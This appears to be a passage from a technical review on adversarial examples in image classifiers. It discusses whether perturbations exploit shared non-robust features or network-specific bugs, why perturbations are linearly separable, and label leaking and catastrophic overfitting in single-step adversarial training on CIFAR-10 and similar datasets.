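| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fool the attacked network but almost never fool other networks. A network trained on the relabeled images learns to recognize the objects but assigns them the wrong labels. These perturbations exploit a quirk of one trained network, which Nakkiran calls a bug. Nakkiran thinks that ordinary attacks find features, but that bugs are also plentiful.

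A second example shows that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one epoch, but once it had memorized the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image.

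Nakkiran avoids the formal definition of a non-robust feature in this argument and considers it vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features by that definition. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile function that takes the same values on all the data and differs only on images that never occur.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so a network would still be vulnerable if every bug were removed. They also saw support for their view in Nakkiran's results. Training on the perturbations that fail to transfer to other networks also teaches a network nothing about clean images, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

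Engstrom and colleagues also make a weaker argument in their reply. Their fixed-rule network relied more on the non-robust features than on the objects, matching the correct labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels 16.2%. They say that if PGD added only a little of the non-robust features, the network would have relied mostly on the objects. In Nakkiran's replication with an L∞ limit, the network did rely mostly on the objects, matching the shifted labels 40.4% of the time and the correct labels 23.7%. It still learned something about clean images that it could not have learned from the objects, but which of the two a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack and the training.

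Nakkiran also noticed that the relabeling experiment implies the kind of poisoning that Fowl and colleagues later carried out. If an attacker perturbs each image toward the next class but keeps the correct label, this is the same experiment with the classes renamed. The trained network should then mistake each class for the one before it, as often as the network in the relabeling experiment was right.

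### Telling the two kinds apart

Ordinary attacks might exploit shared features, the peculiarities of one network, or both. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure which of these an individual adversarial example uses. The paper begins by repeating the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10.

| Perturbations in the relabeled images | Random targets | Fixed rule |
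|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Nakkiran's construction | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The figures are accuracies on clean, correctly labeled test images. The random-target result for Nakkiran's construction is new. The construction leaves out patterns of the target class, but it may also add patterns of the original class, because it lowers the other networks' loss for the original label. Under the fixed rule, these added patterns would strengthen the misleading connection between the objects and their new labels, which might hide anything useful in the perturbations. Random targets remove that connection, and the accuracy is still close to guessing, so the perturbations seem to contain very little that helps with clean images.

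To score a single adversarial example, Crawford and colleagues train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They average the four networks' predicted probabilities, written $\tilde p$, and compare the averages for the original image and the adversarial example:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde p(x),\ \tilde p(x+\delta)\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between clean images of the two classes}}.$$

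*JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. The denominator is needed because more confident networks give larger distances. A score of 1 means the four networks respond to the change as they would to swapping a cat picture for a real deer picture. A score near 0 means their answers hardly change. Crawford and colleagues call such an adversarial example an adversarial bug.

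Suppose the networks give a cat picture probabilities of 90% for cat and 10% for deer, and a deer picture the reverse. With the distance in its usual square-root form, a perturbation that raises the cat picture's deer probability to 15% scores about 0.09, and one that raises it to 20% scores about 0.16. A score below 0.10 therefore means that the perturbation has changed the other networks' probabilities by only a few percentage points.

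The method assumes that networks trained from different starting weights end up with similar decision boundaries because they learn the same predictive features. If an attack changes such a feature, it should affect all the networks. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this similarity for convolutional networks, and warn that the assumption may fail where results vary a lot between training runs.

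This assumption could fail because a genuine feature would look like a bug if only the attacked network had learned it, and a flaw would look like a feature if all five networks shared it due to their common architecture and training data. The relabeling results support the assumption for perturbations built not to transfer, but they don't validate intermediate scores. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum rather than two separate kinds.

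### What ordinary attacks use

Crawford and colleagues ran a targeted attack with 100 PGD steps at several L∞ limits on three ResNet-50 models, one trained normally, one adversarially, and one with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM, explained below). They scored only the successful attacks. The table gives the share of these that scored below 0.10.

| L∞ limit | Normal training | SAM | Adversarial training |
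|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

For the normally trained network, most of the weakest successful attacks are bugs, but almost none are at the usual limit of 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do, and that attacks switch to features once the limit is large enough. They found the same trend on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, where the share of bugs fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

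Shares of successful attacks can mislead because few attacks succeed at the smallest limit. At 1/255, the normally trained network still classified 66.5% of the images correctly, compared with 94.1% without an attack. Multiplying each share by the drop in accuracy suggests that bugs affected roughly 18% of the test set at 1/255, 36% at 3/255 and 14% at 5/255. As the limit increased, bugs therefore became more common before they disappeared.

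Nakkiran's attack found a bug for nearly every image at 8/255, so the 0.2% doesn't mean that bugs don't exist at that limit. Ordinary PGD finds other perturbations instead, perhaps because, as Crawford and colleagues suggest, the features that predict the label influence the loss most during training and so dominate its gradient.

At 5/255, bugs make up a larger share of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network than on the normally trained one, but far fewer attacks on it succeed. By the same rough count, bugs affected about 4% of its test images, compared with 14% for the normally trained network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against small bugs and also encourages a network to learn more robust features.

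### Bugs and sharp minima

Bugs are also easier to undo. Crawford and colleagues took adversarial examples with perturbations limited to 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. The bugs, which were built not to transfer, kept it only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network's prediction returned to the original label.

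The loss around the examples suggests why. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the target label as they moved away from an adversarial example in two random directions. For an example with a high score, the loss stayed low over a fairly wide area, much as it does around a clean image with its correct label. For a bug, the loss rose steeply, so the example lay in a narrow minimum. The plots cover only single examples, but the results with SAM are consistent with them.

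SAM trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} L(w + \epsilon, x, y)\Big].$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, ε for a small change to them, and ρ for the limit on that change's size. Adversarial training has the same form, but applies the worst change to the image instead of the weights. Earlier research found that SAM makes networks somewhat more robust to small perturbations and suggested that it does so by encouraging robust features.

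SAM seems instead to remove bugs and leave the non-robust features as fragile as before. At 1/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. On SVHN, at 3/255, it cut the share from 34.7% to 0.2%. Crawford and colleagues then measured how large a perturbation must be to manipulate the features that the networks share, by following the gradient of the four other networks until the attack succeeded. The average L2 length was 0.38 both with and without SAM, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

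The same scores help explain another of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. They built a "robust" version of CIFAR-10 by starting from a random training image and changing it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to a chosen target image. They then gave the changed image the target's label. They wanted to keep only the features that a robust network uses, so that normal training would produce a robust network. It partly worked. Under attacks with an L2 limit of 0.25, a network trained normally on these images classified 48% of test images correctly, compared with 4% for one trained normally on the original images and 82% for an adversarially trained one.

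Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that accuracy under attack at 8/255 was only 2.0%, against 61.6% with adversarial training. A dataset of robust features doesn't prevent a network from having bugs, but most of the successful attacks didn't rely on them. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at that limit scored below 0.10, so most worked by changing features that other networks trained in the same way also used. The network had therefore learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain none.

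## What the gap does and does not show about non-robust features

The gap between perturbations and clean images looks like further evidence for the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they rely on non-robust features. The argument would go like this:

1. A linear classifier fits adversarial perturbations more easily than clean images.
2. The perturbations must therefore contain a pattern that strongly predicts the label.
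3. That pattern is a feature of the clean data, which the attack has copied into the perturbation.
4. Since a faint perturbation can carry the pattern, the pattern is non-robust.

The first premise is well supported for CIFAR-10, where Yu and colleagues found a gap of 42 points for untargeted perturbations and 50 for targeted ones. The second follows from the first, because a linear classifier has too little capacity to fit 50,000 arbitrary labels. But the label in the second premise is the one the attacker used to compute the perturbation, whereas a useful feature has to predict the correct label of a clean image. The third premise goes from predicting the attacker's label to predicting the correct one without any evidence.

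### The counterexample of an untrained network

The third premise does not follow, because perturbations are also linearly separable when the attacked network has learned nothing. In Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues, the separating direction is $-W^\top a$, which depends only on the network's random starting weights. It would be the same whatever task the network was later trained on. In their experiments, a linear model also perfectly fit perturbations from an untrained ResNet-18.

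A random direction could resemble a feature of the data by chance, but in thousands of dimensions the resemblance is usually slight. So the first two premises can hold for an untrained network's perturbations while the third is false.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present their theorem as an explanation of the relabeling experiment. They write that Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial perturbations "can create predictive signals", and that "our work first gives rigorous proof why this happens in theory". If "this" means only that perturbations predict the labels used to make them, the proof establishes it for the networks it covers. But the relabeling experiment measured accuracy on clean images, which neither theorem covers. Even in Theorem 3.6, which applies to slightly trained networks, the direction that separates the perturbations is fixed before training. The theorems explain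 label leakage, which Ilyas and colleagues designed their experiment to rule out as a cause of the result.

Other remarks in the same paper fit the leakage interpretation better. Zhang and colleagues call the perturbations a "perfect shortcut", contrast them with the "true features" of the images, and suggest that adversarial noise has little to do with the image it was computed for.

### Perturbations made of training images

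Training could change what the perturbations contain without making them any less separable. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves that this happens in a simple case. The network has one hidden layer and classifies inputs into two classes. It uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number γ instead of replacing them with zero. Half of the output weights are positive and half are negative, and they stay fixed while training adjusts the hidden weights in infinitely small steps for an unlimited time.

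The proof also needs training images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest of $N$ images, no two different images may have a dot product larger in size than

$$\frac{\gamma^3 R_{\min}^4}{3N R_{\max}^2}.$$

Under this condition, an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that the trained network sorts inputs exactly as a linear classifier would. The direction of that classifier is a weighted sum of the training images, each with the sign of its label:

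$$q = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k, \qquad \lambda_k > 0.$$

An attacker who wants the label $y'$ and may add a perturbation of length ε does best to move straight along $q$. Kumano and colleagues therefore define the perturbation as

$$r = \varepsilon\, y'\, \frac{q}{\|q\|}.$$

All perturbations with the same target label are then the same vector, and perturbations with the other label are its negative, so the two classes are trivial to separate.

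Unlike $-W^\top a$, $q$ comes from the data. Its dot product with a training image $x_n$ is roughly $\lambda_n y_n \|x_n\|^2$, because the other images in the sum are nearly perpendicular to $x_n$. The product has the same sign as the correct label, so a linear classifier that learned $q$ from perturbations alone would also classify every clean training image correctly. The third premise is therefore true here, at least for the training images.

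CIFAR-10 cannot meet the conditions of this proof. For images of equal length, the proof requires the cosine of the angle between any two to be below 1/150,000 in absolute value. But the Welch bound implies that among 50,000 vectors in 3,072 dimensions, some pair has a cosine of at least 0.017 in absolute value. The proof also limits ε to the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$, whereas the usual limits grow as $\sqrt d$. For 50,000 images, the extra factor of $1/\sqrt N$ makes the limit more than 200 times smaller.

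### What a second network learns from them

Kumano and colleagues then analyzed the relabeling experiment by training a second network of the same kind on the perturbed images and their target labels. Their Theorem 4.1 splits its decision boundary into two terms:

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, y'_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\, \frac{\langle q, z\rangle}{\|q\|}.$$

Here $z$ is a new input, $y'_n$ is the target label of image $n$, and the $\lambda'_n$ are the second network's weights for the training images. The first term comes from the mislabeled pictures and the second from the perturbations. With random target labels, the pictures' contributions mostly cancel, while the perturbations all contribute in the direction of $q$. If $z$ correlates weakly with all the training images, the first term is at most of order $d/N$ and the second is of order $d/\sqrt N$.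 With enough images, the second term dominates and the second network agrees with the first. Theorem 4.2 proves this in the limit of many images and dimensions, except for inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

A variant adds the perturbations to images of pure noise, so the second network trains on no natural images and cannot learn from objects or backgrounds. Theorem 4.4 shows that it still agrees with the first network on nearly any input if there are at least as many noise images as original training images and the number of dimensions exceeds the square of the number of noise images. With 3,072 dimensions, this allows at most 55 noise images.

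Their experiments go well beyond these limits. In one, they trained the first network on 1,000 images of random noise in 10,000 dimensions, then added its perturbations to 10,000 fresh noise images. A second network trained on the result classified 99% of the original 1,000 images correctly. Without the perturbations, it scored 50%. Even this dataset misses the orthogonality condition by a factor of more than 100, so the effect evidently doesn't depend on the condition as strictly as the proof does.

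The labels of those 1,000 images were assigned by coin flip. The first network memorized them, and its perturbations passed on that information. The information can't help any classifier label a new image, because there is no right answer to predict. The experiment therefore shows that perturbations can carry what a network has learned, which may or may not include patterns that are useful on new data.

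For real images, Kumano and colleagues used deeper networks and tested them on clean, correctly labeled images they had not trained on. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST of pictures of clothing, with ten classes each. These are the accuracies for perturbations with an L2 limit:

| Training images and target labels | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed natural images, random wrong class | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
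| Perturbed natural images, next class | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| Perturbed noise, random class | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |

The noise results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are good evidence for the third premise in trained networks. An accuracy of about 30% is three times the accuracy of guessing, and the perturbations were the only source of information about digits or clothes. For MNIST, changing ten pixels of each noise image was enough to reach 33.2%.

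The noise experiment failed on CIFAR-10, the dataset that provides most of the evidence for the gap. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise and photographs may be too different for what the second network learns from one to help with the other. The attack also computes its gradient at a noise image, where the first network may behave differently than at a photograph. The failure therefore doesn't show that perturbations computed from photographs lack features, and the second row of the table suggests that they contain some.

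### Wide networks and the two parts of a perturbation

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the requirement that images be nearly perpendicular. Their theorems hold for any data, perturbation size and training time, and use an ordinary single-step gradient attack. But they require a hidden layer so wide that training hardly changes which units are active. Up to logarithmic factors, the width must exceed $d^2$ times the square of the two networks' combined training time. For CIFAR-10 images, $d^2$ alone is about 9.4 million, though a width of about 100 was enough in experiments with artificial data.

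Their Theorem 3.3 gives the direction of a perturbation. In its simplest form, for a loss that is linear in the network's output, the perturbation of image $x_n$ is parallel to

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\, A(x_n, x_k)\, x_k \;+\; \xi_n.$$

$T$ is the training time. For ReLU, $A(x_n, x_k)$ is the expected share of hidden units that are active for both $x_n$ and $x_k$, so training images that resemble $x_n$ contribute more. The sum again combines training images, each with the sign of its label, and it can grow in proportion to $T$. The remainder $\xi_n$ comes mainly from the initial weights, and its length stays bounded up to logarithmic factors.

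This formula connects the two theories. Before training, $T$ is zero, so the perturbation is just the remainder, the gradient $W^\top D_x a$ from Zhang and colleagues' proof. As training continues, the perturbation contains more and more of the training images. Either part can make the perturbations separable, so we cannot tell from a perfect linear fit which one the classifier is using.

Kumano and colleagues also proved that a second network trained on the perturbations alone agrees with the first on a clean input if three conditions hold. The first two are that the input is far enough from each network's decision boundary, calculated without that network's remainder. The third is that the input falls on the same side of both boundaries. More dimensions always help to meet the first two conditions, whereas more images, larger perturbations or longer training help only up to a point.

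The theorem does not require the first network to be right, so agreement is again not the same as accuracy. Neither paper settles the fourth premise. The earlier paper states that it does not consider whether the features in the perturbations are robust. The later one acknowledges that its features are only weighted sums of raw images, while deep networks also learn more abstract features.

### An example with a robust feature

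A small calculation can separate the last two premises. Suppose that the data have two classes, and that each image is

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z.$$

Here $y$ is +1 or −1, μ is a fixed vector in 3,072 dimensions, and $z$ is random noise with variance 1 in every dimension. The best linear classifier takes the sign of $\langle \mu, x\rangle$. If μ has length 2σ, this classifier is wrong only when the noise along μ is more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is 97.7%.

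An attack on this classifier gives perturbations along μ, with a sign that depends on the target label. An attack on an untrained linear classifier gives perturbations along a random direction $u$. A new linear classifier fits either set perfectly, because each consists of one vector and its opposite.

The two perturbation datasets have exactly the same gap, but only one contains a feature of the clean data. A classifier that has learned μ from the perturbations scores 97.7% on clean data, the best possible. One that has learned $u$ scores about 50%, because the cosine between $u$ and μ is typically about 0.018, which moves the accuracy only 1.4 points above or below chance.

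That feature is also robust. An attacker who can add any perturbation of length 0.5σ can reduce the classifier's accuracy only to 93.3%. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a feature is non-robust if an attacker can push its correlation with the label below zero. Here the attack lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.67, and pushing it below zero would take a perturbation longer than 2σ. But the linear fit to the perturbations is perfect at any length, so it doesn't show whether the feature is robust.

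The gap arises because the perturbations lack the variation within classes that images have. Perturbations with the same label are identical, while images of the same class differ by noise in every direction, including along μ, which puts some images on the wrong side of the boundary. The gap would be wider if the classes overlapped more. If μ were half as long as σ, the best linear classifier would score 69.1% on clean data, and the gap would be 31 points instead of 2.3.

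Intermediate cases follow from the formula for wide networks. Take σ = 1, ReLU without biases, and a new classifier that uses the average direction of the perturbations, with their signs adjusted for the label. Two unrelated images share about a quarter of the hidden units, so the part of the average that comes from training has a length of about $T/2$ and points along μ. The part that comes from the initial weights has a length of about 1/2 and points in a random direction. A rough calculation then gives:

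| Training time $T$ of the attacked network | Fit to perturbations | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 81% |
| 1 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | 100% | 96% |

The perturbations go from containing nothing about the data to containing almost everything a linear classifier could use, and the fit doesn't change.

Gaussian data are much simpler than photographs, and results about them do not always carry over. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports that a linear classifier trained on Gaussian data under an arbitrarily strong attack can still reach perfect accuracy on clean data, which doesn't happen with CIFAR-10. We therefore can't use the earlier Gaussian example to estimate how much of a real perturbation comes from features, but it does show that the gap alone cannot establish the third or fourth premise.

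The experiments on real images support the same conclusion. If the gap measured non-robust features, it should be largest for normally trained networks, which rely on those features the most. But the linear fit is perfect for untrained networks, and Zhang and colleagues found a substantially better fit for adversarially trained networks than for normally trained ones.

### How the choice of label reverses the pattern

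All of this assumes that each perturbation is labeled with the attack's target class. If the attack is untargeted and each perturbation keeps the original image's label, a linear classifier still fits the perturbations perfectly, but it does so by learning −μ. This is because the attack pushes an image of class +1 toward class −1, so the perturbation points along −μ but has the label +1. On clean data, this classifier is wrong whenever the best classifier is right, and its accuracy is 2.3%.

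| Perturbations and their labels | Fit to perturbations | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Along μ, target label | 100% | 97.7% |
| Along μ, original label | 100% | 2.3% |
| Along a random direction, either label | 100% | about 50% |

With two classes, an accuracy of 2.3% is as much evidence of a shared pattern as 97.7%, because reversing every answer turns one into the other. Only an accuracy near 50% would suggest that the perturbations are unrelated to the data.

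Using the original labels instead of the target labels makes no difference to the fit, but it can turn mostly right answers on clean images into mostly wrong ones. With ten classes, this effect depends on the attack. If the attacker always targets the next class and the perturbations contain real features, bird images receive cat patterns, and a classifier that learns these patterns with the label "bird" will call clean cats birds.

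An untargeted attack does not target a single wrong class, so the confusion is less regular. Perturbations computed from cat pictures may remove cat patterns and add dog patterns in one case and frog patterns in another. Because all of these perturbations keep the original label "cat", the new classifier may then classify a clean dog or frog as a cat.

Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images with untargeted perturbations and the original labels. It scored 6.25% on clean images, below the 10% expected by chance. Reversed labels could explain this, but the low score alone is weak evidence for them. A network that has learned a meaningless shortcut might assign all clean cats to one arbitrary class and all clean trucks to another, and score below 10% by bad luck.

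The new networks' mistakes are stronger evidence that they learn real patterns with the wrong labels. Fowl and colleagues found that the distribution of classes these networks predicted for clean images closely matched the distribution of classes the attacked network had assigned to its adversarial examples. Four of the five architectures they tried also scored below 10%, which is unlikely to be bad luck. Their targeted attacks and relabeled images gave further evidence, so reversed labels probably account for most of the below-chance accuracy.

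But reversal doesn't always push accuracy below chance, because a deep network also learns from the correctly labeled objects. When Fowl and colleagues halved the perturbation limit to 4/255, the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images was 40.1% with the untargeted attack and 23.8% with the targeted one.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, analyzed this competition in a Gaussian model. It has one robust feature with mean $y$ and $d$ non-robust features with mean η$y$, all with the same variance. The attacker shifts every non-robust feature by 2η toward the wrong class, so that its mean becomes −η$y$, and keeps the correct labels. The best classifier for the altered data still uses the robust feature correctly but reads all the others backwards. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and the variance is 1, its accuracy on clean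 data is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - d\eta^2}{\sqrt{1 + d\eta^2}}\right).$$

With η = 0.01, accuracy is about 73% for 3,072 non-robust features, 50% for 10,000 and 5% for 50,000. It falls below chance only when the non-robust features together outweigh the robust one.

Tao and colleagues also considered an attacker who shifts the non-robust features toward the correct class, making them three times as strong. The classifier then relies on them too much, which lowers its accuracy on clean data, but always by less than the reversal does. With 10,000 non-robust features and η = 0.01, accuracy falls from 92% to 90%. Both attacks leave a pattern in the training data that predicts the label, but only the reversal makes that pattern misleading on clean images.

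### The measurement that would decide it

The direct test of the third premise is to run the linear classifier fitted to the perturbations on clean test images. The test would use perturbations from a trained network and from an untrained one, with target labels in both cases. If the classifier does well on clean images only when the attacked network was trained, the pattern behind the easy fit includes features that the network learned from the data. If its accuracy stays near 10% in both cases, the easy fit is due to something else.

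Published experiments come close to this. Kumano and colleagues trained two-layer networks on perturbations alone and tested them on clean data. Their main experiment used two Gaussian classes much like those in the example above, with perturbations of length only 0.01. The new network's answers matched the original network's more closely as the number of dimensions grew. They ran the same test on real images of the digits 1 and 2 (MNIST) and of T-shirts and ankle boots (Fashion-MNIST). But the new classifier was not linear, and the attacked network always had some training, so these experiments do not show what the linear pattern itself contributes or how it compares with the pattern from an untrained network.

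Comparing attacked networks by how well a new network learns from their perturbations is an established method. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) used it on CIFAR-10 to compare a network trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data. The paper ran the relabeling experiment with each network and used the new classifier's accuracy on clean images to measure the non-robust features that the attacked network had learned. The poisoned network's features were much more predictive. The same comparison between a trained and an untrained network, using a linear classifier trained on the perturbations alone, would provide the missing figure.

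The result would need careful interpretation. Zhu, Miao and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images gets only about 39% of test images right, so a score of 30% would be close to the most we could expect. An untrained network's score might also differ by a few points from the 10% expected by chance, because photographs vary most in broad patterns such as overall brightness, and classes differ in these, so even a random direction can carry a little information about the class. Averaging over several untrained networks would give a fairer baseline. Perturbations are also tiny compared with images, so constants that the classifier learned from perturbations may be wrong for photographs. Subtracting the average image first and readjusting the constants would reduce that problem.

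A score near 10% for the trained network would not refute Ilyas and colleagues, because their new networks were deep and could have learned patterns in the perturbations that no linear classifier can use. It would mean only that those patterns differ from the one that makes the perturbations so easy to fit.

A high score would not settle the fourth premise, but the premise is easy to check for a linear classifier. If $w_c$ and $w_j$ are the classifier's weights for the correct class and a rival, the worst perturbation of length ε reduces the correct class's lead over that rival by exactly $\varepsilon\,\|w_c - w_j\|$. One could therefore calculate how many of its correct answers on clean images would stay correct under an attack of a given size. If most would, the classifier would have learned a largely robust feature from the perturbations, as in the Gaussian example.

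## Whether easily fitted perturbations hamper adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, a ResNet-18 scored 94.2% on clean CIFAR-10 test images after normal training and 82.2% after adversarial training against PGD with a limit of 8/255. In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops partly because perturbations are easy to fit, so during adversarial training the network "may fit these adversarial noises rather than the true features". They do not test this possibility.

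Easily fitted perturbations could plausibly hamper adversarial training because each one carries a hint about the correct label that clean test images lack. A network that relied on this hint would do well in training and badly on clean images, like the networks that Yu and colleagues trained on perturbed data. But their perturbations were fixed before training, whereas the perturbations in adversarial training change whenever the network does.

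### Label leaking in single-step training

The clearest early sign that a network can use the hint comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. The experiments trained Inception v3, a large image network, on ImageNet. In every batch of 32 images, 16 were single-step adversarial examples computed against the current network, with limits drawn at random up to 16 brightness levels. One network trained on FGSM examples, which use the true label. Another trained on examples that step toward the class the network considers least likely, which do not. Each then faced its own kind of attack:

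| Attack in training and testing | Clean images | Limit of 2 levels | Limit of 8 levels | Limit of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step toward least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first network scored up to 12 points higher on adversarial images than on clean ones. The paper calls this label leaking and explains that a single-step attack using the true label changes the image in such a simple, predictable way that a network can learn to recognize the change. Computing perturbations without the true label, for example by stepping toward the least likely class or a random one, avoids the problem. The effect also vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

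In the same paper, after 90,000 training steps, a network trained without adversarial examples scored 76.8% on clean images and one trained on FGSM examples scored 74.9%. Networks trained on steps toward the least likely class or a random class scored 76.3% and 76.4%. Computing the perturbation without the true label therefore avoided about 1.5 of the 1.9 points lost with FGSM. This fits the conjecture, but the effect is small, and the two methods differ by only 0.7 points in the longer runs in the table.

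High accuracy on adversarial examples does not prove that a network infers labels from the perturbations. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack never received the true labels. It suggests that single-step training changes the gradients around an image so that a step meant to raise the loss lowers it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that single-step training can reach its lowest loss with a network whose loss is far from linear around each image. FGSM relies on linearity, so it can fail against such a network even if the network infers no labels from the perturbations.

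### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also fail abruptly, through what is called catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes more robust for some epochs, then its accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero while its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a network predicts labels from perturbations. They gave each image a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, which should make the network less likely to choose it. An ordinary network would match the random labels less than 10% of the time. After catastrophic overfitting, a ResNet-18 trained with a perturbation limit of 16/255 matched them more than 90% of the time, and one trained with 8/255 about 40%.

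The label reading was concentrated in a small part of the network. Removing one of the 64 first-layer channels from the 8/255 network cut its accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed its clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The network had evidently learned to read labels from the perturbations as well as recognize the objects.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the images. They gave each CIFAR-10 class a coarse pattern of light and dark and added it to every image of that class at strength β. They ran FGSM training with perturbation limits of 4/255 and 6/255, at which training on the original images does not collapse. The network collapsed when β was about equal to the limit. When β was much smaller, the network ignored the patterns, and when β was much larger,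 it could rely on them and stay robust.

To find out what the networks had learned, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images without the patterns and on images with another class's pattern. A normally trained network relied on the patterns alone. A network trained against PGD used both the patterns and the original images. The FGSM-trained network also used both at first, but after the collapse, at about the eighth epoch, it used only the patterns. They explain this in three steps:

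1. The added patterns are easy to learn but not enough for robustness, so the network has to combine them with features of the photographs.
2. Combining them makes the network more nonlinear, and its loss curves more sharply around each image.
3. FGSM assumes that the loss is nearly linear, so it stops finding harmful perturbations. The network is then free to drop the harder features and keep the easy ones.

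The collapsed network's loss ended up about 100 times more curved than the PGD-trained network's. As a control, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with the added patterns. The network then had nothing to combine, its loss stayed fairly flat, and it did not collapse at any of the strengths they tried.

These experiments support a different claim from Zhang and colleagues' conjecture. In them, the easy pattern is part of the training images, and the perturbations keep the network from relying on it alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the perturbations after the collapse as meaningless because they no longer resemble the added patterns, but the random-label test by He and colleagues shows that such perturbations can still carry labels. The findings are compatible if the labels are in fine detail. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that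 perturbations became finer-grained after the collapse, and He and colleagues found that the channels that detect the perturbations respond to fine detail.

### Clean accuracy after the collapse

Clean accuracy usually rises when the collapse begins, whereas it should fall if using perturbations to classify displaced what a network learns about images. The table includes results from *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that collapsed networks respond to class-wide triggers hidden in the perturbations.

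| Study, dataset and limit | Clean accuracy without collapse | Clean accuracy after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80.9% | 85.6% |
| Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 68.0% | 76.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 73.3% | 80.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 48.7% | 39.4% |

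The collapse lowered clean accuracy in only one of Zhao and colleagues' eight comparisons, the CIFAR-100 result. Still, collapsed networks do worse on clean CIFAR-10 images than normally trained ones, which score about 94%. The collapsed networks have no robustness to multi-step attacks, so robustness cannot explain the shortfall. Reliance on perturbations might account for some of it, but so might training only on perturbed images.

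Zhao and colleagues tested their explanation by penalizing perturbations that resembled the average for their class, which prevented the collapse in all eight comparisons. They take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but measures that do not target class patterns also prevent the collapse. Their own penalty on unusually large weights does so, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that removing fine detail from the images does too, at least at 8/255.

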